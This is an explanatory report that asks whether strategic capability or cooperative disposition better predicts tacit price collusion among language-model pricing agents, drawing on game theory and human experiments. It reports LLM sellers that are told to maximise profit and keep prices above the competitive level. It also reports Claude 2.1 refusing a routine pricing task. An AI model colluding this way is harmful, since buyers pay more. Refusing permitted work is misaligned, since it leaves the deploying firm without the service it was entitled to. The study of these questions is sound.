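# Does strategic capability or cooperative disposition better predict collusion among AI agents?

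## What would it mean to predict collusion among AI agents?

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software holds prices above the competitive level at buyers' expense. Hotels and airlines have used software to set prices for decades, and online sellers followed. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that in 2015 more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Some firms have since begun to set prices with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A firm can tell such a model in ordinary words to earn as much as possible and let it decide how.

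Firms, AI developers and competition authorities would like to know before deployment whether a group of AI agents will collude. Two properties look like warning signs. Strategic capability is the ability to plan over many rounds, predict rivals' reactions and work out which conduct is profitable when the same competitors meet repeatedly. Cooperative disposition is a tendency to benefit the other players even when doing so lowers the agent's own payoff. Whether capability or disposition is the better predictor matters for capability-based risk assessment, which judges how dangerous a system is by what it can do and ties safeguards to capability thresholds.

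### Two sellers with one instruction

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a language model run each of two competing sellers. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set prices simultaneously, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority, but did not suggest retaliating against a cheaper competitor or avoiding price wars, and did not mention that the competitor was software. The agents could not message each other.

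The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Over the last 50 rounds the price averaged 1.79, about a fifth above the competitive price of 1.47. A single owner of both sellers would have charged 1.92.

### What counts as collusion

Collusion is conduct by which competitors keep prices or profits above the competitive level at the expense of a third party who takes no part in it. For example, shops that collude harm their customers, who pay more or go without, and bidders who collude to keep bids low in an auction harm the seller.

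Economists distinguish explicit from tacit collusion, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explained in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). Explicit collusion works through messages or an agreement, as in a cartel. In tacit collusion, prices stay high without either, with each competitor setting its own price knowing that the others will react to it. The two agents in the experiment could communicate only through their prices, so any collusion between them was tacit.

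Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms rather than the prices they charge. According to *Algorithms and Collusion*, courts generally want some proof of contact between the firms, so tacit collusion usually escapes the rules even where it costs buyers as much as a cartel would.

Economists also disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, where punishment means cutting prices in response to a rival's undercutting, so that the undercutting is unprofitable. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, learning algorithms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. Algorithms without memory cannot punish, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that these had failed to learn a good strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms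 in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise distinguishes collusion from merely pricing above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any case in which learning algorithms produce such prices without a human designing them to.

The definition of collusion affects whether capability or disposition predicts it better. An agent that cannot remember or look ahead cannot run a scheme of reward and punishment, so under the strict definition it cannot collude, and capability predicts collusion partly by definition. If collusion is defined by outcome, whether capability predicts it is an empirical question. However, some of the high prices that count as collusion under this definition may be mistakes, and identifying them requires looking at what a seller does after a rival cuts its price.

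### The standard simulated market

In most of the experiments, sellers play a repeated game, in which the same players face the same strategic situation many times and can react to what happened before. A player's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values profit in the next round relative to profit in this one. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so a profit of 100 in the next round is worth 95 now.

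The market that they adopted for studying pricing algorithms has become the usual one, and Fish and colleagues kept its parameters. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. Demand follows a logit formula, under which buyers shift gradually toward the cheaper product instead of all leaving at once for the lowest price. They may also buy nothing. For every 100 potential buyers, seller 1 sells

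100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 at the end stands for the option of not buying. Profit is price minus 1, times units sold.

The competitive price, or one-round Nash equilibrium, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. Here it is about 1.47, and each seller sells about 47 units and earns 22.3. If one seller moves to either 1.40 or 1.55 while the other stays at 1.47, its profit falls to 21.8.

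The monopoly price, about 1.92, maximises the sellers' joint profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) uses it as the upper benchmark for measuring how far algorithms collude. At that price each seller sells about 37 units and earns 33.75, while 27 of every 100 potential buyers buy from neither seller, compared with 6 at the competitive price. The monopoly price is not stable in a single round, because a seller that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns 40.5 and leaves the rival with 17.3. Sellers can sustain the monopoly price only if something stops them from undercutting each other, and the theory of repeated games is largely about what can stop them.

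### The collusion index

Prices from different markets are hard to compare, because the benchmarks move. With four sellers instead of two, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05, as Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculated. Researchers therefore usually report a ratio, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain and which others call the collusion index:

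**collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

The index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. Suppose each seller in the two-seller market earns 30 per round, an invented figure. The index is then (30 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or 7.71 ÷ 11.46, which is 0.67. If a price war pushed profit down to 20, the index would be −0.20.

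The GPT-5.2 agents earned 27.19 on average, for a collusion index of 0.43. If both sellers had stayed at their average price of 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, for an index of 0.89. Prices must have varied a good deal, between runs or between the two sellers, which reduced profits. An average price and a collusion index can therefore suggest quite different levels of collusion in the same experiment.

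Lee points out another weakness of the index. It falls when prices are too high as well as when they are too low. If both sellers charged 2.35, each would earn 22.3, the same as under competition, and the index would be 0. At 2.50 it would be about −0.55, as in a severe price war, even though buyers would be paying far more than a monopolist would charge. Because a negative profit index alone does not show that buyers got a good deal, Lee also reports a version based on prices.

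### Ability, disposition and propensity

A strategically capable agent can work out the consequences of its actions, including how its rivals will respond. For example, a seller at 1.92 that is considering the cut to 1.60 would count the 40.5 it would earn in the next round, expect its rival to cut its price too, estimate how long the low prices would last, and compare its total earnings with and without the cut. An agent can be good at pricing without being able to do this. Fish and colleagues first ran several models as the only seller in a market, and they used GPT-4 in their main experiment because it alone reliably found the best price. That test measured whether a model could learn from sales data, but not how well it could predict a rival, because the market had no rival in it.

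Cooperative disposition can be tested with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. If the game lasts a single round, a system that cooperates gives something up for the other's benefit, because the other player has no later chance to return the favour. The system's cooperation score in such a game is used as the measure of its disposition. The score is harder to interpret if the game runs for many rounds, since a selfish player that understands repeated play may also cooperate for as long as it benefits from doing so.

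Propensity is how often a system does something when it is able to. A seller that could sustain high prices in every market but does so in three out of ten has a propensity of 0.3. Propensity can change while ability stays the same. Fish and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 model two versions of its instructions. One repeated the goal of long-run profit, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The first version led to higher prices.

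The propensity to collude is different from cooperative disposition, though the two are easy to confuse. Cooperative disposition is a general trait that a tester can measure in another game, before any market exists. The propensity to collude is part of what the tester wants to predict, and cooperativeness is only one possible source of it. Others include instructions, habits learned in training, and profit-seeking.

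### A weak claim and a strong one

Suppose a tester scores many AI systems on strategic capability (S) and cooperativeness (K), then observes the collusion index D in markets where those systems set the prices.

- **Weak form:** capability adds predictive information that cooperativeness lacks. A forecast of D from S and K together beats a forecast from K alone.
- **Strong form:** cooperativeness adds nothing once the tester knows capability. A forecast from S and K together is no better than one from S alone.

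The strong form is interesting only if the weak form also holds, because cooperativeness would also add nothing if neither score predicted collusion. The weak form can be true while the strong form is false if capability provides most of the information but cooperativeness still accounts for some of the differences among equally capable systems.

Lee compared cheap models from four companies, with their reasoning settings at or near the minimum to keep capability roughly equal, and found very different levels of collusion. Capability alone therefore does not fully explain collusion, but this does not refute the strong form, which says that *cooperativeness* adds nothing. The differences among the four models count against the strong form only if they line up with differences in cooperativeness, and they might come from something else, such as each model's opening price. The models may also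 not have been equally able, since price tier is only a rough stand-in for strategic capability.

Scoring systems one at a time is also difficult because, when different models shared a market in Lee's experiment, the outcome depended on which models were present. A forecast for a single system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rivals.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Strategic capability could predict collusion without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. More capable language models tend to be newer, and their makers have trained them on more text and for different purposes. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that publicly available writing on antitrust, including their own paper, may push models toward anticompetitive pricing. If so, collusion could rise along with capability because both rise with the amount of training text, and making a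 model worse at planning would not make it price more competitively.

The same problem arises with people. Fish and colleagues discuss a study by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with higher cognitive skills favour keeping prices high. This correlation can't show whether the managers' opinions about undercutting shape their prices or whether cognitive ability does so directly. Software agents allow a better-controlled test. Fish and colleagues reset their simulation to an earlier round and replaced the agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was higher than it had been originally. They also erased the agent's other notes, so the new sentence may not explain the whole increase, but unlike a table of scores, the test involved an intervention.

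A predictor of collusion can be good enough for screening even if it doesn't cause collusion. An authority deciding which pricing agents to inspect first needs only a score that reliably correlates with collusion, while a developer trying to reduce collusion needs to know what causes it. A correlation may also break down when conditions change, for instance if developers start training their most capable models not to collude on prices.

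### Four kinds of agent

Capability and cooperativeness are separate properties, so a system can have both, one or neither. In the table, "kind" means kind to the other sellers.

| Agent | If only capability matters | If only cooperativeness matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able and kind | High prices | High prices | Highest prices |
| Able and unkind | High prices | Competitive prices | In between |
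| Unable and kind | Competitive prices | High prices | In between |
| Unable and unkind | Competitive prices | Competitive prices | Lowest prices |

Testing whether capability or cooperativeness better predicts collusion requires agents that have one property without the other. Capable but uncooperative agents should keep prices high out of strategic calculation if capability matters, while cooperative but less capable agents should do so out of goodwill if cooperativeness matters. Agents that are high or low in both properties don't help, because either property alone gives the same prediction for them. If the most capable models in a study were also the most cooperative, the study would include few agents with only one of the properties, and both properties could correlate strongly with collusion.

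The signs in the table also depend on whom the agent is kind to. The prisoner's dilemma has two players and no customers, so cooperating there harms nobody. In a market, buyers pay for the rival's gain, so an agent that cares about buyers has a reason to keep its price low. An older model, Claude 2.1, showed something like this in the solo pricing test that Fish and colleagues ran. It refused to continue in two of its three runs, and explained one refusal by saying that pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers". An agent that is also kind to buyers might score high on a test of cooperativeness and still collude less than a selfish one. A cooperativeness score could then predict collusion with the opposite sign from the table's, or with no consistent sign if kindness to rivals matters more in some systems and kindness to buyers in others.

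## Why can self-interested sellers keep prices high, and which abilities does that take?

In the standard market, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92 can earn the most that round by charging 1.66. This raises its profit for the round from 33.75 to 41.17 per 100 potential buyers. Under competition, it would earn 22.29. Sellers that meet repeatedly also have to consider what the rival will do next.

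### When undercutting does not pay

The simplest plan that can keep prices high is the grim trigger. Both sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them undercuts, and after that both charge the competitive price for good. Neither needs to care about the other. Suppose a seller earns M per round while the collusion lasts, D in the round in which it undercuts, and N per round once prices are competitive. With a discount factor of δ, colluding in every round is worth

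M + δM + δ²M + … = M ÷ (1 − δ)

and undercutting now is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that colluding is at least as profitable when

**δ ≥ (D − M) ÷ (D − N).**

The top of the fraction is the extra profit from cheating once, and the bottom is the fall in profit from the round of cheating to the rounds of punishment. In the standard market the threshold is (41.17 − 33.75) ÷ (41.17 − 22.29) = 7.42 ÷ 18.88, or 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give about 0.40 for the same market. At their discount factor of 0.95, colluding forever is worth 675 and undercutting only 465.

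The threshold discount factor varies with the market. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) worked out the case of identical products, where the slightest price cut wins every customer and competition drives profit to zero. The threshold is 1/2 with two sellers and 1 − 1/n with n sellers. It rises with the number of sellers because each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and more customers to win by cutting its price. At a discount factor of 0.6, two sellers could hold the monopoly price, but three could not hold any price above cost.

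When products differ, as they do in the standard market, collusion weakens gradually as sellers become less patient. A seller with a discount factor of 0.3 would hold the price at 1.60, though not at 1.92. Holding it at 1.60 requires a discount factor of only about 0.10 and gives a collusion index of 0.43. Simulations with simple learning programs show a similar gradual change. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the index fell smoothly from over 0.8 to 0.16 as the discount factor dropped to 0.35. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026), it rose from −0.03 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.56 at 0.9.

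Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for a punishment to work. It must cost the cheater enough to deter cheating, and carrying it out must be in the punisher's own interest once the cheating has happened. A return to the competitive price meets the second condition because no seller gains by being the only one to leave that price. Even a short punishment can meet the first. One round of competitive pricing costs the cheater 11.46 in the following round, which outweighs the gain of 7.42 whenever the discount factor is above 0.65. Sellers that forgive after a round or two can therefore collude almost as securely as unforgiving ones, and their collusion can recover from a single mistake. The programs in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues also learned temporary punishments, with prices climbing back gradually.

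For most firms these thresholds are easy to meet. If interest is the only reason to prefer profit now, a firm that faces a 10% annual rate and changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997 per round. But the software that sets the firm's prices may discount future profits differently. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that nobody clearly understands how language models discount future payoffs, and that this may depend on the instructions as well as the model.

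### Patience permits collusion without selecting it

The grim trigger is one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself whatever the others did. In the stronger version that economists use, the threats behind each equilibrium are also credible, meaning that players would want to carry them out.

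In the standard market at a discount factor of 0.95, two sellers could sustain any shared price from 1.47 to 1.92. They could also sustain unequal prices, with one seller charging less and earning more. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, because a seller gains nothing by raising its price alone if the rival never follows. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists can list the possible equilibria of an industry but cannot deduce from theory which one will emerge.

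Experiments with people confirm that players often fail to cooperate even when cooperation could be an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 participants played prisoner's dilemmas. Most of the games were repeated, with a random draw after each round deciding whether the game continued. The probability of continuing acts as the discount factor, since a later round counts for less if it may never happen. By their seventh game, participants cooperated in the first round 14% of the time when cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49% of the time when it could, though the rates varied widely with the payoffs.

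### Doubt about the rival raises the bar

Much of that variation comes from the risk that a rival won't match a price increase. The threshold of 0.39 leaves out this risk because it assumes that the rival is already colluding. In a market without messages, a seller that raises its price first doesn't know whether the rival will follow.

Suppose that each seller chooses between two plans: start at the monopoly price and follow the grim trigger, or charge the competitive price throughout. A seller that starts high against a rival that never will earns 11.8 in the first round, where it could have had 22.3. If the rival is willing, both earn 33.75 in every round. Starting high pays if the seller thinks that the rival is likely enough to be willing, and Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, give the minimum probability as

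**(1 − δ)s ÷ [δ − (1 − δ)(g − s)].**

Here g is the extra profit from pricing competitively against a willing rival, and s is the loss from starting high against an unwilling one, both as fractions of the gain from joint collusion, M − N. In the standard market g is 0.27 and s is 0.92. For starting high to be worthwhile, the probability that the rival is willing must be at least 56% at a discount factor of 0.5, 20% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.95. A patient seller can gain from trying collusion even with a rival that is probably unwilling, because it risks a loss in one round for higher profits in many later rounds.

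By the same formula, if the rival is as likely to be unwilling as willing to cooperate, a seller must be patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.54, or about 0.58 if the seller can hedge by opening at an in-between price near 1.59. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when it is the better plan at even odds. In the pooled data, participants in their seventh game cooperated in 56% of first rounds when cooperation was risk dominant and in 16% when it was not. Among games where it was risk dominant, people cooperated more when a smaller chance of a willing partner was enough to justify it.

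With more sellers, each has more reason to doubt that all the others will keep prices high. Vespa and colleagues tested this with a repeated game in which cooperation succeeded only if everyone in the group cooperated. With their payoffs and a 75% chance of another round, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player saw at least a one-in-three chance that all the others would cooperate. In a group of two, that threshold applies to one person, but in a group of four, each of the other three must seem at least 69% likely to cooperate, if their choices are independent. Cooperation differed in the predicted direction in all four comparisons where the model predicted a difference.

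They also removed the doubt directly by letting participants exchange messages before play. In one setting, this raised cooperation after the first round from below 1% to 80%. Messages did not increase lasting cooperation in another treatment, where the researchers had changed the chance of another round so that collusion was barely an equilibrium. The increase in the first setting is good evidence that doubt had been holding people back, since messages changed what players expected of one another but not the payoffs. The minimum-probability formula predicts tacit collusion, so it is of little use when competitors can talk.

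### The abilities that collusion requires

A selfish seller in this theory needs four abilities. It must value later rounds, predict how its rival will react, work out that this reaction makes restraint profitable, and settle on the same price as its rival without discussing it. These abilities are the part of strategic capability that matters for tacit collusion.

A seller that does not value later rounds undercuts its rival whenever that raises its current profit. If two such sellers start at 1.92 and each sets the best price against its rival's last one, the price falls to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49 before settling at 1.47. It would end there even if they remembered every earlier price and predicted each other perfectly.

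Patience does little to keep prices high unless a seller can predict how its rival will react. A seller that assumes its rival will stay at 1.92 expects to earn 41.17 in every round if it undercuts. At a discount factor of 0.95, it values undercutting at 823 and colluding at 675, but undercutting will earn it only 465 if the rival follows the grim trigger. Greater patience increases the gain this seller mistakenly expects, which makes it more inclined to undercut.

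A seller that foresees retaliation must still draw the right conclusion from it. It may notice that prices tend to fall after a cut but never compare 675 with 465, or compare only the next two rounds with the present one. It must also understand that it has to retaliate when its rival cuts, because retaliation is what makes it profitable for the rival to keep its price high. If the seller stays at 1.92 while the rival charges 1.66, the rival earns 41.17 every round and has no reason to stop undercutting.

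The last ability is coordinating without talking. Two sellers may both understand all of the above and still fail because one is aiming for 1.92 and the other for 1.60. Each then sees the other's price as a provocation or a mistake. Sellers can avoid this by converging on a focal point, meaning an obvious price or division of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues expect focal points to be harder to identify as sellers become more numerous and less alike. Language models seem able to use focal points in some settings. In the simulated auctions of *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models that could not communicate sometimes coordinated on a particular moment to accept the payouts that a platform posted.

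Coordination can also be specific to one partner. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, learning programs had an average collusion index of 0.65 with the partners they had trained with and 0.14 with new partners. Each program had presumably learned habits that fitted those of its training partner. A planner that could work out a stranger's reactions and find a price the stranger would also find obvious should lose less coordination when its partner changes, though the comparison did not include one.

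Lin and colleagues point out that the folk theorem guarantees that cooperative equilibria exist for patient players, but not that a particular agent can reason its way to one.

### Sellers that care about each other's profit

Sellers can also reach high prices with none of these abilities, if they are kind to each other. Suppose that each seller maximises its own profit plus w times its rival's, so that w = 0 is a selfish seller and w = 1 is a seller that values the rival's profit as much as its own. In a single round of the standard market, the price at which neither wants to change is

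**price = 1 + 0.25 ÷ [1 − (1 + w)q]**

where q is the fraction of potential buyers that each seller serves at that price. At w = 0 this is the competitive price, and at w = 1 it is the monopoly price.

If a seller raises its price slightly from 1.47, about 89 of every 100 customers it loses buy from the rival. A selfish seller counts all of them as lost, but a seller with w = 1 counts the rival's profit from those 89 as its own, as a single owner of both businesses would. It therefore has more reason to raise its price.

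| Weight on rival's profit (w) | One-round price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wants only to be ahead) | 1.25 | 12.2 | −0.88 |
| 0 (selfish) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.58 | 26.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 30.7 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

These sellers need no memory and no forecast beyond the current round, and they make no threats. A moderate weight on the rival's profit is enough for most of the effect, and the sellers put no weight on what customers lose.

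One kind seller is enough to raise both prices. If one seller has w = 1 and the other is selfish, the kind seller charges 1.85 and the selfish one charges 1.63, which is above the competitive price because its rival charges so much. The collusion index for the pair is 0.67. The selfish seller earns 38.4. The kind seller earns 21.6, slightly less than it would under competition, so its owner might well replace it. A strategic seller facing an unwilling rival instead tries a high price for a round or so and then goes back to competing.

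Concern for the rival raises the one-round price and also makes undercutting less attractive, so the two routes can combine. If both sellers have w = 0.25 and judge profits accordingly, the discount factor needed to hold the monopoly price falls from 0.39 to 0.33.

Other social preferences can make cooperation easier to sustain but riskier to start. *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) calculates thresholds for players who dislike being ahead of their partner and dislike being behind even more. In one of its games, the discount factor needed for an equilibrium with cooperation was 0.14 for players who cared only about money and 0 for players with these preferences. But the discount factor at which cooperating was the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect rose from 0.40 to 0.65. These players feel guilty about exploiting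 a cooperative partner, but they also mind being exploited more, which makes the first cooperative move riskier. In the paper's experiment, with 770 participants, the model in which players cared only about money accurately predicted how cooperation rates differed between treatments.

### Two routes to the same price

Selfish sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 and the four abilities can hold the price at 1.92 forever. So can kind sellers with w = 1 that think one round at a time. Either route is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Economic theory therefore cannot establish whether capability or disposition better predicts collusion among real AI agents. The answer depends on how much the agents that firms deploy vary in capability and disposition, and on whether they use their abilities and act on their dispositions. Some agents may also reach high prices through learned habits that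 involve neither.

Sellers can charge the same high price for different reasons, and a price cut can reveal which reason applies. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.92, and an experimenter takes over one and cuts its price to 1.66. A grim-trigger seller responds by dropping its price to 1.47. A seller with w = 1 that chooses its best price for one round drops only to 1.86, because it values its rival's profit as much as its own.

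### Capability also helps a seller to cheat

The abilities that make collusion possible also help a seller see when breaking it is profitable. The clearest case is a market with a known last round. Undercutting in that round earns an extra 7.42, and the rival has no later round in which to retaliate. A rival that foresees this undercuts one round earlier, because holding back would not prevent the final undercutting. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Lin and colleagues did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be, partly to avoid this. People do not usually reason all the way back, but Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation near the end as a hallmark of games with a known length.

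A slow rival also gives a seller an opportunity to cheat. If the rival takes k rounds to notice a price cut, the cheating seller collects 41.17 in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and collusion holds only if δ^k is at least 0.39. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, collusion survives a delay of 18 rounds but not 19. A seller that can estimate its rival's delay can tell whether cheating is worthwhile, while a less capable one may keep colluding out of caution. Where sellers know when the market will close, or can hide their price cuts for long enough, greater strategic capability should lead to less collusion.

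## Among people, does intelligence or altruism better predict cooperation in repeated games?

In experimental games, researchers can set the incentives and measure people's reasoning ability and generosity separately, which is hard to do in a real market. The closest human counterpart to two sellers who could collude is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is like keeping the price high, defecting is like undercutting, and defecting in response to a defection is like punishing the undercutter. Cooperation can be an equilibrium under the same condition as collusion, with the probability of another round acting as the discount factor.

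### Groups sorted by reasoning ability

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, brought 792 students to a laboratory on two days. On the first day, the students took personality questionnaires and the Raven test, a set of puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern. On the second day, the researchers put most of them in sessions with people who had similar Raven scores, or similar scores on a personality trait, without telling them so. The other sessions were mixed.

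In each round of the main game, both players earned 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. After every round the game had a 75% chance of continuing, and when it ended each player got a new partner from the same session. Defecting once gains only 2 points, so cooperation can be an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.08 (2 ÷ 25). By the formula for doubtful players, opening with cooperation is worthwhile if there is at least a 16% chance that the partner is willing to cooperate.

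High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in their first five games. But by the end of the 45-minute session, the high-scoring groups cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low-scoring groups about 40%.

Two results count against the idea that intelligent people cooperate more simply because they are nicer. First, the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Second, when the experiment was repeated with a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose. Cooperation could still have been an equilibrium, but a player needed a 38% chance of a willing partner to justify trying it. In the high-scoring groups, always defecting earned about as much as cooperating conditionally. High-scoring players, who had cooperated a great deal when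 it clearly earned them more, cooperated much less when it did not.

### Why temptation matters

To find out what players with higher reasoning scores were better at, Proto and colleagues had other groups play three more games, each with a 75% chance of another round. In a stag hunt, both players earn the most if they both choose the ambitious option, while a safe option pays less. In a battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they choose different actions, and one then earns more than the other, so the fair solution is to take turns. For the third game, the researchers added a compromise to the battle of the sexes. It pays both players well in every round, but each could earn slightly more by deviating from it.

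| Game | Change in points this round from breaking the efficient pattern | Difference between high-scoring and low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | +2 | Large |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | +4 | Large |
| Stag hunt | −23 | None |
| Battle of the sexes | −25 or −48 | None in how often players earned something |

Intelligence scores mattered when breaking the pattern brought a gain now and a loss later. When breaking it brought an immediate loss, both groups stuck to it. Proto and colleagues explain the difference by goal neglect, a failure to apply a rule that one knows and can state. Low scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, although no strategy the researchers identified made this the best choice. Partners retaliated after each lapse, and small differences in the rate of lapses grew into a large gap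 in cooperation. High scorers punished defection at least as often as low scorers did, which taught their partners that defecting was not worthwhile.

High scorers also chose better strategies. They decided faster and so played more games, but the gap remained when the researchers compared players with equal experience. At that point, the most profitable strategy in both groups was conditional cooperation, which means cooperating at first and punishing defection. In the high-scoring groups, 21% of players always defected, compared with 43% in the low-scoring groups.

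High scorers took turns more often in the ordinary battle of the sexes, by over 10 percentage points, but this did not raise their earnings. Taking turns requires players to coordinate without talking, an ability the prisoner's dilemma mostly does not test.

### The group matters as well as the person

Part of the advantage came from the group a player was in. With equal experience, a player who switched from always defecting to conditional cooperation gained 11.7 points a round in a high-scoring group but only 6.8 in a low-scoring one, where more partners were defecting. Cooperation was about 14% lower in low-scoring sessions than in mixed ones, but high-scoring and mixed sessions did not differ significantly. Grouping players by score therefore seems to have harmed low scorers more than it helped high scorers.

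In the later paper *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) reported more cooperation and higher earnings overall when people with high and low intelligence scores played in mixed groups than when they were separated. Low scorers gained from mixing, while high scorers lost. If the same holds in markets, a capable seller might draw a less capable rival into keeping prices high, and the sellers' average ability would poorly predict how much they collude.

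### Personality and the first move

Proto and colleagues also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism, trust and a liking for cooperation. In the first rounds, agreeable groups cooperated about 10% more than disagreeable ones. The difference shrank with experience, and over the whole session it was small and statistically insignificant.

When the researchers pooled all their prisoner's dilemma data, agreeableness was the only personal characteristic that significantly raised first-round cooperation. More agreeable people had 4.5 times the odds of cooperating, while the reasoning score had no significant effect. Disposition therefore predicted first moves better than ability did, though ability better predicted where the players ended up.

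Groups low in conscientiousness cooperated over 15% more than groups high in it. The researchers traced this to caution, one component of the trait. A cautious person is reluctant to risk the 12-point payoff, much as a seller may be reluctant to raise its price before a rival does. This reluctance affects whether cooperation starts, but it is not part of either strategic ability or kindness.

### Altruism matters where cooperation does not pay

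Personality questionnaires measure generosity only indirectly, but *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) measured it with real money. Its 278 participants, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer reversed one move in eight at random, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

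Cooperation could have been an equilibrium at every benefit level without those reversals. The reversals made always defecting the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, but higher benefits still allowed equilibria that start with cooperation. Participants then played a dictator game, in which they divided $6 between themselves and a stranger who had not taken part and had no say in the split. Forty-five percent gave something.

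Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, people who gave money cooperated more, by an estimated 0.16 on a scale where 1 means cooperating in every round. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the estimated difference was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Selfish players were more likely to always defect where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Where it could be one, they were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

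Strategic reasoning should predict cooperation better than goodwill when future payoffs give even selfish players a reason to cooperate. Altruism is a reason to cooperate whatever the future holds, but it adds little predictive power when generous and selfish players both have an incentive to cooperate. Patient sellers in the standard market have this incentive. On this reasoning, a kindness score would be more useful for sellers that value later profits too little for punishment to deter them.

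Other results support the same conclusion. In each situation the researchers described, most participants rated earning the most in the long run as a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the partner. The researchers also calculated how players would behave if they valued a partner's payoff at 22% of their own (w = 0.22 in the theory of kind sellers). The predictions roughly matched actual play where cooperation was not profitable, but overstated cooperation where the returns were high.

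The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the size of the contrast suggests. The difference between the two effects was significant only after the researchers controlled for age, gender and other characteristics. The estimated effect of altruism where cooperation was profitable, 0.04, has a 95% range from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the true effect could be substantial. In those sessions, people who gave larger amounts were significantly more forgiving after a partner's defection. The evidence for the condition in which altruism mattered comes from only 72 people.

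Dreber and colleagues did not measure reasoning ability, so their experiment cannot show that it explains the cooperation that altruism did not, but some results hint that it could. At the highest benefit, 23% of players always defected and earned about 21 units per game, while the most profitable strategies earned almost 30. The researchers suspect that these players had not learned how many others would cooperate in return. Some of the cooperation at the lowest benefit may also have been a mistake, since it takes a difficult calculation to see that random reversals made cooperation unprofitable.

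### A pricing game in which few traits mattered

Another experiment, at Virginia Commonwealth University, gives less support to either predictor. In it, 92 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated pricing game in which each player chose a high, medium or low price. Both games had a 93% chance of continuing after each round. A week later, 87 of the students returned for tests of patience, trust, generosity to a charity, strategic skill, the ability to plan ahead and other traits.

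The researchers found few traits that had an effect in the same direction in both games. Planning ahead predicted neither how individuals played nor how often a pair cooperated. Generosity to the charity did not predict mutual cooperation either. The strongest evidence for ability came from a test of whether a player chose an option that was better whatever the other player did. Replacing a player who failed it with one who passed raised the frequency of mutual cooperation by 17 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 7 in the pricing game. But this effect was not consistent when the researchers combined the two players' scores in other ways. Only seven of the study's 180 estimates remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

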